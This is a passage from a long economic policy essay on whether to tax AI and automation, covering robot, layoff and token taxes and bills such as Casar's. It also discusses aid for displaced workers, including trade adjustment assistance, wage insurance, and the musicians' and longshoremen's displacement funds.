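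Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that the best robot tax is temporary. In their model, today's routine workers can no longer move into other occupations, so the government taxes robots to protect their pay until they retire. Younger people can choose their skills knowing that robots are coming, so the best tax falls to zero once the older workers have left. Beraja and Zorzi's tax also fades out, but they justify it by displaced workers' inability to borrow. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that using a robot tax to reduce inequality, alongside a more progressive version of the current US income tax, lowers output substantially. A fully redesigned income tax would reduce inequality with a smaller loss of output.

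Neither argument depends on the firm having harmed anyone. A supporter of step three of the pollution argument can't use these rates to estimate the harm, because the rates measure how much output a government should give up for equality.

In 2017 South Korea's government moved to reduce a tax credit for firms that invested in automation, a change often called the first robot tax. If the credit fell from 5% to 3%, a machine priced at 100 million won would cost a firm 97 million won instead of 95 million. The cut discourages automation just as a 2% tax would, but the firm still receives a subsidy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites a study suggesting that the Korean change could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. EU policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

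Korea could cut its credit without deciding what a robot is because the credit already had a definition, but a new tax would need one. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, who asks, "What counts as one robot?" Software is harder to classify, since the same billing program, with the same invoice, may replace clerks in one office and help them work faster in another. If the tax covers only purchases that replace workers, an inspector has to work out what the firm would have done without the program, and the firm has an incentive to say it bought the program to improve service. A tax on all robots and software would also fall on those that displace nobody.

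### Taxing the layoff

A layoff tax avoids this problem because the government can count dismissals without knowing the reason for them. It therefore also covers layoffs caused by moving work abroad.

The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole gave the main argument for a layoff tax in *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection* (2008). In their model, workers fear losing income more than firms do, and nobody knows when a worker is hired how much the job will be worth. Under the best arrangement, people who lose their jobs receive benefits, and each firm pays a tax equal to the benefits its layoffs cause.

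Suppose a worker would produce $300 a week for a firm during a slack winter, her time at home is worth $100 a week to her, and unemployment benefits are $400 a week.

| Each week | She stays | Laid off, no tax | Laid off, firm repays the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and worker together | $300 | $500 | $100 |
| Insurance fund | $0 | –$400 | $0 |
| Total | $300 | $100 | $100 |

Without the tax, the firm and the worker can both gain from a layoff that costs the country $200, because the fund pays for it. The tax leads them to keep the job. This is an externality argument in Pigou's sense, and the price is known because the government has records of the size of the benefit.

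The rule needs adjusting when Blanchard and Tirole relax their assumptions. A nearly bankrupt firm may be unable to pay. Workers who are expensive to dismiss can hold out for higher wages. And firms may avoid hiring people who are more likely than others to be laid off.

The tax also recovers only what the fund pays out. Benefits of $400 a week for 26 weeks come to $10,400. The firm that replaces its clerk with software saves $5 an hour, or about $10,000 a year, so it earns back the tax in just over a year. The clerk whose next-best job pays $18 an hour loses $24,000 a year. A tax equal to her benefits might delay the firm's decision to automate but would rarely change it.

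The United States has long had a partial version of this tax in its state unemployment insurance, where an employer's rate rises with its past layoffs, a practice known as experience rating. But the rate is capped, so a firm already paying the top rate can lower its tax bill by laying off workers. Suppose a state taxes the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay at no more than 6%, or $420 a worker. An insurer with 200 staff that already pays the top rate owes $84,000 a year. If it dismisses half of them, its rate cannot rise, and its bill falls to $42,000.

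The system appears to affect both layoffs and hiring. The economist Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that the gap between what layoffs cost the fund and what firms repaid accounted for about 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs. In a temporary layoff, such as one in a slack winter, the firm expects to call the worker back, so a modest charge can change its decision. Replacing people with software is not seasonal, so the effect on automation is probably weaker. Andrew Johnston used Florida's records in *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand* (2021) and found that firms hired fewer people after their rates went up, while layoffs and wages did not change. Much of the burden therefore fell on people looking for work, who had nothing to do with the earlier layoffs. The Tax Foundation also argues that the system discourages hiring and gives firms a reason to use contractors, whose departure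 does not count as a layoff.

The largest gap in a layoff tax, when applied to AI, is that a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15% of an insurer's clerks leave each year and it replaces none of them, it loses half its clerks in less than five years and owes nothing. This is gentler on the clerks than a mass layoff, and a government worried mainly about sudden job losses might consider it a success. But the harm then falls entirely on the graduates the insurer would otherwise have hired. A new insurer that opens with software instead of clerks also owes nothing.

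### Taxing the use of AI

A token tax applies to both of these firms because it depends on how much AI they use now, not on whom they used to employ. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI developers charge business customers by the token.

The most detailed proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced in August 2026. As Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), a large AI company would pay either 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. Casar told The New York Times, in *The A.I. Token Tax*, that using both measures stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. A company that sells all its tokens at market value would pay the 3%. The 2% charge applies only when the tokens are worth more than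 one and a half times the revenue, which could happen with a free chatbot.

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower and rise when it is higher. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an unofficial summary, the bill measures unemployment with U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, charities and others to create jobs in fields such as child care, house building and infrastructure. Up to a fifth could go to training. Casar compares training, when it is the only response, to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". The new jobs would not be reserved for people replaced by AI, so the tax would not directly compensate the clerk.

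At the starting rate of 3%, the tax would raise money but save few jobs. If the supplier of the $25 software passed on the full tax, the price would rise by 77 cents, and the insurer would still replace its clerk. The rate would have to be about 17% for the insurer to keep her. A 3% tax would also offset only a small part of the tax system's bias towards machines, which Casar presents as another purpose of the tax. Every $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion, enough to pay for 50,000 jobs costing $60,000 each.

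The rising rate has a better justification than the bill's sponsors give, since a layoff harms workers more in a slump. But the rate would rise with unemployment whatever the cause, so an ordinary recession would make AI more expensive for every firm, including those that had laid off nobody.

Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, propose taxing AI when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. Nobody yet knows whether AI will on balance replace workers or make them more productive, and in their model a fixed tax chosen for one of these cases does great damage in the other. Of the policies they compare, only theirs improves welfare in both cases. In practice, an independent body would set the rate of a national sales tax on AI according to wages or to the unemployment that AI causes. Wages would be easier to use, because the body would otherwise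 have to decide which job losses AI caused, and economists have disagreed about that for years.

In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, Raghuram Rajan, a Chicago economist and former governor of India's central bank, proposes taxing the AI tokens a firm uses, because American employers pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. The rate would start low and rise as the government learned from experience. Rajan would combine the tax with a credit for training staff, which a firm could claim in thirds, one for each year the trained worker stays employed.

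Suppose a firm earns a $6,000 credit for training a clerk and can claim $2,000 of it each year she has a job, even with another employer. Firms usually hesitate to pay for skills that workers can take to a competitor, and the credit would reduce that concern. It would also give an employer that has decided to automate a financial interest in whether its clerk finds another job. Rajan suggests the government could let firms use the credit only against the token tax. The firms that use the most AI would then have the most to gain from training people. But most trained workers would have stayed employed anyway, so part of the money would go to firms whose training made no difference.

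Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also support a token tax, but only on personal use of AI. They would exempt businesses, because a tax on something firms use in production adds to costs at every stage and discourages investment. For the same reason, they oppose taxes on owning robots or computing power. Their concern is public revenue, because about three-quarters of US federal tax comes from labour, and some of it will disappear if AI takes over paid work.

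This version taxes a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay but not an insurer that replaces 100 clerks with software. It might fund the government, but it could not slow displacement. Exempting businesses makes sense if they choose efficiently between people and software. But if many clerks earn a surplus, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, a tax on business use is the only token tax that could prevent waste, so the dispute depends on the size of that surplus.

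A tax on business use also has a drawback, because it applies equally to AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. Rajan gives the example of a nurse practitioner who can treat more illnesses with medical AI. Her clinic would pay the same rate per token as the insurer.

Casar's bill would tax some uses of open-weight models, which companies can download and run without paying a developer. According to Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys such a model would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. This would exempt firms that use the model for other purposes, but an inspector would still have to judge why each firm adopted it.

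### How far the bills have got

None of these charges is close to becoming federal law. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) was referred to two House committees. PRIA lists no votes on it and one sponsor added since, Ro Khanna. All four sponsors are Democrats. If this Congress does not pass the bill, Casar would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought Sanders's share levy unlikely to become law under Republican control, and Casar's bill faced the same difficulty. Sanders has also planned a robot tax. The Republican senator Josh Hawley told the Washington Examiner, in *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI*, that he was open to discussing it, while his colleague Rick Scott opposed anything called a tax.

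Other proposals from the summer of 2026 fall on data centres. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Senator Mark Warner's bill to stop firms deducting the full cost of data centres at once, Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax their operators' receipts, and Representative Andrea Salinas's bill to charge them one cent per kilowatt-hour. The insurer would see only a slightly higher price for software. These measures might suit a town worried about its water and electricity, but they charge firms for lost jobs only indirectly.

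Such taxes have more support outside Congress. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll for the campaign group Working Families Power in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates wants a tax on tokens and robots, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, the same rate as in Casar's bill.

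### AI from abroad and AI on the firm's own computers

A fixed charge per token would tax two firms differently for the same work, because the same sentence can come to more tokens in one model than in another, and more in some languages than in English. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging a percentage of the price instead, with different rates for different families of models. At 10%, a customer who spends $1 on tokens pays 10 cents in tax, however many tokens the dollar buys.

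The tax office would still have to trust the seller's figures, because customers see only the model's answer, not the tokens used to produce it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the cloud companies whose computers run the models should count the tokens. If that failed, the government would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model.

These checks do not work for a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, since there is no seller, price or cloud company. Irwin and colleagues list this as a problem for further research. The problem grows with the tax rate. An insurer that spends $10 million a year on AI would pay $300,000 under a 3% tax, which is hardly worth avoiding. At 17% it would pay $1.7 million, enough to employ a small team to run a model in-house. The firms with the largest AI bills, which are probably replacing the most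 people, would find it easiest to avoid the tax this way.

Foreign suppliers are a similar problem. Rajan notes that the American government cannot track payments to them as easily as payments to domestic ones, though he thinks it could solve this. Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where people use the AI, so moving a data centre abroad would not avoid it. Countries without AI companies of their own could also collect it. But an insurer could still avoid the tax by hiring a foreign company that uses AI to process claims, because the insurer would be buying claims processing rather than tokens. To prevent this, a government would have to tax imported services according to how their suppliers produced them, which it could rarely find out.

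### Who bears the tax

The insurer pays the tax on its AI tokens, but it may not bear the cost. If every insurer pays the same tax, premiums will probably rise. If foreign insurers compete without paying it, the insurer's owners and staff bear the cost. Who bears the cost also depends a lot on how many companies sell the AI.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, approach this by asking how an AI company that took its promises to serve humanity seriously would set its prices. They consider one company with a monopoly on AI that can do certain kinds of work. A company that cares only about profit follows Lerner's rule:

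(P – MC)/P = 1/ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly buyers react to price, so that at ε = 2 a 1% higher price reduces sales by about 2%. A company with a social mission replaces the 1 with a number M, which falls below 1 if the company values its customers' gains and can rise above 1 if it wants to protect workers' jobs. The table uses a marginal cost of $10, ε = 2 and illustrative values of M.

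| What the company cares about | M | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1 | $20.00 |
| Profit and general welfare | 0.5 | $13.33 |
| Profit and avoiding disruption to jobs | 1.2 | $25.00 |

Lehr and Restrepo then applied their full formula to 525 American jobs, assuming AI could do each one at half the cost. A company that valued general welfare should charge less than the most profitable price for every job, because the savings far outweighed the effect on inequality. A company concerned with stable jobs should charge more than that price at first, while workers adjust.

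Lehr and Restrepo conclude that governments should be wary of taxing AI. A monopolist already sells less AI than would be best for the country, in order to keep the price up, and this protects workers at the expense of customers. A tax pushes the price up further. With the figures above, a 3% tax on revenue has these effects:

| | One supplier | Many competing suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the tax | $20.00 | $10.00 |
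| Price with the tax | $20.62 | $10.31 |
| Fall in the amount of AI used | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Cost to customers and suppliers of each $1 raised | $2.05 | $1.03 |

In both cases customers pay the whole tax through a higher price. The monopolist also loses 5.9% of its profit because it sells less, and this is a loss to the country too, since profit is what remains after costs. These totals leave out whatever workers gain from slower automation. For the tax to be worthwhile, workers would have to gain more than a dollar for each dollar raised if there is one supplier, but only three cents if there are many.

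Today's market lies somewhere in between, since several companies sell leading models and others give slightly weaker ones away. Lehr and Restrepo accept that more competition among suppliers strengthens the case for protecting workers. Their model also assumes competitive labour markets, which leaves out the surplus that Restrepo estimated with Acemoglu. Restrepo and Korinek, whose doubts about taxing AI depend on their assumptions about competition and wages, both advise Anthropic as members of its economic council.

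Opponents also warn of slower growth. The Tax Foundation counts slow adoption of software among the causes of Japan's stagnation since 1990 and calls policies meant to slow AI foolish. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whose views Leddy summarises, expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption while achieving far less than its supporters hope. They would rather raise taxes on capital income in general. A 3% tax would do neither much harm nor much good. But the rate of about 17% needed to keep the clerk in her job would cut AI use by nearly a third, at the clinic as well as at the insurer, if customers react as strongly as in the example.

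## Helping displaced workers without charging the firm

A government could let the insurer replace its clerks with untaxed software, then use public money to help the clerks. Many economists who accept that displaced workers lose a lot prefer this remedy.

### Why the employer may be the wrong payer

Suppose a firm with 20 staff replaces ten clerks who each earned $60,000. At Davis and von Wachter's average loss of 1.7 years' pay, the clerks lose about $1 million in total. Charging the firm that sum might close it and put the other ten people out of work, whereas 150 million taxpayers could cover it for less than a cent each. This argument for using taxes is strongest for small firms. A large company can bear the charge more easily, because its shareholders usually own shares in other companies too. Sharing the cost also does not always make it small, since each taxpayer would owe $680 a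 year if a million such clerks lost their jobs every year.

Public help can also go to everyone who needs it, however they lost their job. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, a paper for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Jacob Leibenluft (2026) points out that aid reserved for workers displaced by AI could give a well-paid professional far more help than a low-wage worker laid off for some other reason.

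No one knows which workers AI will displace. An economist in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recalls that about ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so a subsidy to retrain radiologists would have been wasted. The economist would instead strengthen unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states and covers people in every industry.

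Others would still make eligibility depend on whether AI caused the job loss. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* calls for a separate AI Displacement Insurance. The best reason for separate insurance is that new technology can make a job loss worse, as Braxton and Taska found. The Argument cites similar research on telephone operators by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross. After automatic switching arrived, young people who might have become operators found other work, but existing operators suffered. A programme could allow for this without establishing why each person lost their job, by paying more to people who stay out of work longer or whose pay falls further.

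### Sixty years of aid for workers who lost out to trade

The United States has tried paying people according to why they lost their jobs. In 1962 Congress paired lower tariffs with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers harmed by imports. President Kennedy argued that such workers should not "be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". The Kaldor-Hicks test does not require that losers be compensated, but the programme was meant to compensate them at least partly, with money from taxpayers rather than from the importers who gained.

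To qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers originally had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Leibenluft reports that officials received 26 applications over more than six years and approved none. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. James Dorn wrote in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* that people used the programme mainly as extra income during temporary layoffs, so it did little to move them into new work. The Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, too large a drop to be explained by changes in why people were losing their jobs.

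Even workers who won could wait years. Former employees of Chevron were in court by 2000, but the U.S. Court of International Trade did not uphold the decision that they qualified until December 2003, in *Former Employees of Chevron Prods. Co. v. United States Sec'y of Labor* (2003). The judge, quoted in Brooks-Rubin's *The Certification Process for Trade Adjustment Assistance*, called the case "a monument to the flaws and dysfunctions" of the Labor Department's administration and said it was not an isolated one.

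The test would be harder to apply to jobs lost to AI. Customs records imports, but no agency records which program took over which clerk's work. Employers would also have reasons to blame software for layoffs or to deny its role.

The official evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance was discouraging. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. Participants fell behind while they trained. After four years they had almost caught up or, on some measures, moved slightly ahead, but this did not make up for their time out of work. *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012) added the cost of government services to the lost earnings and estimated that the program left society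 $53,802 worse off per participant. This estimate leaves out any benefit from making trade deals easier to pass. The evaluators warned that four years might be too short for training to pay off, that the Great Recession was a bad time to look for work, and that participants might have differed from the comparison group in ways the data did not show.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the last of these problems. Some Labor Department investigators approve far more petitions than others, even within the same industry, and cases are assigned to them almost at random, so workers with lenient investigators can be fairly compared with workers with strict ones. Using 20 years of records, Hyman found that retrained workers gave up about $10,000 in income during their courses but earned $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industry and to move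 somewhere with better jobs. The gains faded only in states where training was short. By Hyman's calculation, the programme's benefits to society exceeded its costs.

Hyman's comparison is the more convincing of the two, although it is most informative about borderline cases, where the decision depended on the investigator. It works only if similar workers got different decisions from different investigators, which is a defect in the programme.

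Most of the people Congress meant to help received no help. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. He also describes research by Yotam Margalit on the 2004 election, which found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more in places where more workers had applied for help and been refused.

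Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Since then it has served only workers approved earlier, and the second Trump administration has proposed closing it altogether.

### Topping up pay in the next job

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2015), the program's main income payment went to people who had used up their unemployment benefit and were enrolled in training, so it stopped if they took a job instead. The program also included wage insurance for workers aged 50 or over who took a job that paid less than their old one. They received half the difference between the two wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The new job had to pay $50,000 or less, according to the Century Foundation.

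Take the billing clerk who earned $30 an hour and can now get $18, and suppose that her unemployment benefit is $400 a week.

| Each week, before tax | Income | Gain from taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on unemployment benefit | $400 | – |
| Takes the $18 job | $692 | $292 |
| Takes the $18 job with wage insurance | $923 | $523 |

Wage insurance nearly doubles her reward for going back to work, but it falls far short of full compensation. She would reach the $10,000 limit after about ten months, and she loses $48,000 over the two years.

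*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the program's age limit to test whether wage insurance helps. People who lost a job at 49 were otherwise much like those who lost one at 50, but only the 50-year-olds qualified. According to Leibenluft's summary, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17% over the first two years, then the effect faded to nothing. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more in total over four years, mostly because they spent less time out of work. The government got back more than it spent.

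NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* raises the worry that people will take the first bad job they find and stay poorly paid once the payments stop. The four-year earnings are reassuring. But the study compares people close to 50 who lost jobs to trade, and a 28-year-old might do better to train for a year than to hurry into lower-paid work. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that, in Virginia, wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance would also do little in a slump or in the future Korinek describes, because it pays nothing to people who cannot find a job.

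### Plans for AI

The Economist called for public wage insurance in a May 2026 cover story on a possible AI jobs apocalypse. The Sling, which argues that firms should pay, attributed such proposals to "neoliberals, potentially at the behest of AI benefactors". Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution proposed insurance against disruption from AI and estimated its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026).

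The cost of any such plan depends mostly on how many people qualify. Under the terms of the old trade programme, paying the full $10,000 to 300,000 people would cost $3 billion, about what a 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise. Paying it to two million people would cost $20 billion. These sums are small compared with the workers' losses because each payment is capped at a low amount.

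In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes policies for two possible futures. If AI raises unemployment only temporarily, displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If jobs become permanently scarce, the government would guarantee people an income and focus less on getting them back to work. Critics such as Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, warn that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions idle. Marinescu replies that research generally finds safety nets reduce work only to a limited extent, and that this matters less when there are few jobs to take.

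Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that unemployment insurance was not designed for large shifts in the structure of the economy. It also excludes most people who are looking for a first job or returning to work after illness or caregiving, as Equitable Growth pointed out in September 2026. Those first-time job seekers include the graduates whom AI may be hurting most. Denmark has a broader system. Employers there can dismiss staff fairly easily, and the state relies on generous benefits and retraining to get people into other work.

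Leibenluft would first raise support for all displaced workers, then add help for those hit unusually hard by a new technology. He wants a fixed deadline for officials to approve claims, and automatic approval for people in high-risk occupations. He favours training courses that providers plan with local employers who are short of staff. These courses have produced large and lasting gains but are expensive. For older workers, he prefers wage insurance to retraining. His think tank's November 2026 follow-up, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace is no excuse for delaying help that workers could use today.

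### Whether the problem is technology at all

Writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to American unions, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that technology had little to do with slow wage growth. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* instead blames policy choices that weakened workers, including those that allowed unions to decline and the federal minimum wage to lose value. For AI, the institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026) recommends better social insurance, fewer obstacles to forming unions and sustained low unemployment. Its proposals would support people who lose a job for any reason.

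Low unemployment is probably the most valuable item on the list, because a layoff costs a worker much more in a slump. A government that kept unemployment low might prevent more harm than most of the schemes above could repair, though slumps may differ from good years in other ways too. Gene Sperling (2026) argues for the same goal in *On AI*, objecting that Silicon Valley has promoted basic income as a way to live with permanent joblessness instead of fighting it.

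Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on pay makes it harder to accept the claim that technology mattered little. Their work also points to a problem with relying on unions to raise wages, because higher wages make automation more attractive unless the union also bargains over when the firm may automate or what it must pay workers who leave.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining, to strengthen both unions and the safety net. People who lost a job would then come into contact with a union, even if they had never worked in a unionised office.

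### Two aims and two instruments

None of this public help stops a wasteful replacement. The clerk with the $18 alternative loses $12 an hour. If taxpayers make up that loss, she is no worse off, but the firm still gains $5 and the country is still $7 poorer. Basic income has the same weakness in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Public help may even encourage automation, since employers can feel less guilty about dismissing people when someone else will look after them.

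The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government generally needs at least as many policy instruments as it has aims. Discouraging wasteful automation and making up workers' losses are separate aims, and a single payment from the firm to the worker will seldom achieve both. Suppose the law made the firm pay the clerk the whole gap between her old wage and her new one. That would stop the wasteful replacement. But if the firm did replace her, perhaps because the software cost only $2, she would be as well off in an $18 job as in a $28 one, so she would have no reason to look for the better job. A lump sum fixed when she left would avoid this, because she would keep it whatever she earned later, but somebody would have to guess her future pay to set the amount.

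The right tax on the firm can also differ from the right payment to the worker. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, the best tax was $30 a day for each automated job, while the displaced worker lost $70. Charging the firm $70 would make it automate too little, and paying the worker only $30 would leave them $40 short. If the two amounts were set separately, the government could charge the firm $30 and pay the worker $70, using general taxes to cover the other $40.

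The 1974 trade law provided for a trust fund that would grow as imports grew, but the government never set it up. Leibenluft suggests that a similar fund could grow with displacement and draw on taxes on those who profit most from AI.

Splitting the charge from the compensation therefore carries a political risk, because once the money passes through the Treasury, a later Congress can keep the tax and drop the help. By the 1970s unions were calling Trade Adjustment Assistance "burial insurance", meaning a small payment in place of protecting the job. Leibenluft thinks politicians also used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. A clerk cannot sue Congress for letting a programme expire, as she could sue an employer that refused to pay the severance promised in her contract.

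## Industries that paid for displacement

A few groups of workers have won promises of payment from the employers who were replacing them. American musicians did so in the 1940s and dockworkers in the 1960s, because each group could stop work that employers badly needed.

### The musicians' royalty

By 1942 radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records where a live band might once have played. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, complained that in no other trade did "the workman create the machine which destroys him" (Mars 2016, *The Silence Was Deafening*). People now make much the same complaint about AI trained on their writing.

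On 1 August 1942 members of Petrillo's union stopped making records. The following February the union offered to return if the companies paid a fee on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians. According to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), the companies refused to pay for "musicians whom they had never employed". They had a point, since the radio stations had done without bands and the record companies had only sold them the discs. A government panel also doubted that there was much harm to pay for. It found no important unemployment among musicians and, according to Time's *Labor Offbeat*, concluded that two in three union members did not depend on music for a living.

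The musicians won anyway. Decca signed in September 1943 and began recording the new hits, while Columbia and RCA Victor feared that their stars would leave for Decca. Both settled in November 1944, a month after Petrillo turned down a personal request from President Roosevelt to end the strike. The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 record. By the end of 1947 the companies had paid about $4.5 million, which the union used to hire musicians for nearly 19,000 free performances in schools, hospitals and other public places.

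The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 then barred employers from paying money to unions, with a few exceptions. The record companies stopped paying, the musicians stopped recording for most of 1948, and the two sides settled on a trust fund under an independent trustee. The companies chose Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had bargained against the union on behalf of broadcasters. They paid the fund between 1 and 2.5% of each record's price, and Rosenbaum used the money to hire musicians for free concerts, whether or not they belonged to the union. Some shareholders sued, arguing that Rosenbaum was really the union's representative, but the District Court for the Southern District of New York disagreed in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* (1959). By then Rosenbaum had paid out nearly $16 million in more than 1.35 million payments, or about $12 each.

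The payments were small because so many musicians could receive them. The session players who made the records got nothing from the fund unless they also played its concerts. In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the session musician Jay Berliner complains that most of the early money went to part-timers who earned their living outside music. Angry session players in Los Angeles formed a rival union, and in 1961 the Federation won them back partly by promising them half of the record companies' payments. The dispute was over whether the royalty was payment for the musicians who made the recordings or compensation for those who had lost work to them. A fund for workers affected by AI would have to make the same choice.

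The royalty was too small to make anyone sell fewer records, and it did not bring back jobs in radio. Leiter counts only 2,450 musicians with steady staff jobs at American stations in 1949. A larger charge on television had more effect, but not the one Petrillo wanted. From 1951, television producers had to pay the union's fund 5% of a show's budget before they could hire any musicians. By 1955, Berliner writes, 80% of those shows used recorded music from overseas.

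The trust fund still operates. It paid for 4,728 free performances in the year to April 2025, at a cost of about $4.6 million, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). Three companies provided about 97% of the labels' contributions. The fund now supports live music, and few of the musicians it pays can have lost a job to the record player.

### Selling the work rules on the West Coast docks

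Longshoremen in the Pacific ports had work rules they could give up in exchange for payment. The rules limited most crane loads to 2,100 pounds, often required eight men in the hold, and made longshoremen unstack and restack cargo that arrived ready to load. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes gangs in which four men worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. An employer who bought a machine still had to hire the required men, so the machine saved little.

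According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union's leaders decided in 1957 to let employers "buy out the property rights" of registered longshoremen. This is the kind of bargain Coase described, except that the longshoremen had won their right by striking. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) set the price at $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already in a fund. In return, employers could bring in machines, halve many of the gangs and handle each load once.

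The $29 million paid for two main benefits. The fund would guarantee registered men 35 hours' pay a week if machinery reduced the available work, but not if poor trade did. Men who retired early at 62 could collect $7,920, a little less than the labour cost of a year's full-time work at the time. Employers could withhold up to $13,650, a full day's contribution, for each day of a work stoppage that broke the agreement.

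Keesling cites an estimate that employers came out $120 million ahead, and Carlsson puts the saving to the industry at about $200 million. On those figures employers gained between four and seven dollars for each dollar they paid. Keesling's data show what happened to the work:

| Pacific ports | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (million tons, counting bulk cargo at a fifth) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 56.5 |
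| Hours worked (million) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons handled per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.31 |

Prices in general roughly doubled over the period, so the real labour cost of moving a ton fell by about two-thirds.

The guarantee ended before workers needed it. Trade boomed in the early 1960s, average hours never fell below 35 a week, and by 1966 the fund had $13 million unused. The union paid 8,726 men $1,223 each out of it. The new contract dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement payment to $13,000. Over the next eleven years containers spread and hours fell by more than half. The union won a new guarantee, of 36 hours a week, only after striking for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. Employers financed it partly through a charge of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked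 within 50 miles of a port. Because the charge rose with each container, it was a small automation tax, unlike the fixed sum agreed in 1960, which gave employers no reason to use fewer machines.

Only men who were fully registered in 1960 could benefit from the original fund. It excluded the other cargo workers described in FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*: casual workers hired by the day, younger men who joined the union after 1960, and "B men", who were only partly registered and took the dirty and heavy jobs that full members left. The historian Sunny Lim is studying 82 B men, many of them young and Black, who lost their jobs in 1963 and fought the union and the employers in court for 17 years. In a 1979 passage quoted by Air Freight News, the union's former research director, Lincoln Fairley, wrote that "no one has been laid off", which can be true only if B men are excluded.

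More than a third of the longshoremen who voted on the agreement opposed it. Eric Hoffer, a writer and longshoreman, said that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money, conditions" it had inherited. Carlsson blames the agreement for the decline of San Francisco's waterfront, which shipping had largely left by the mid-1970s, though Oakland also had more room for containers. The fund paid nothing to nearby bars and warehouses.

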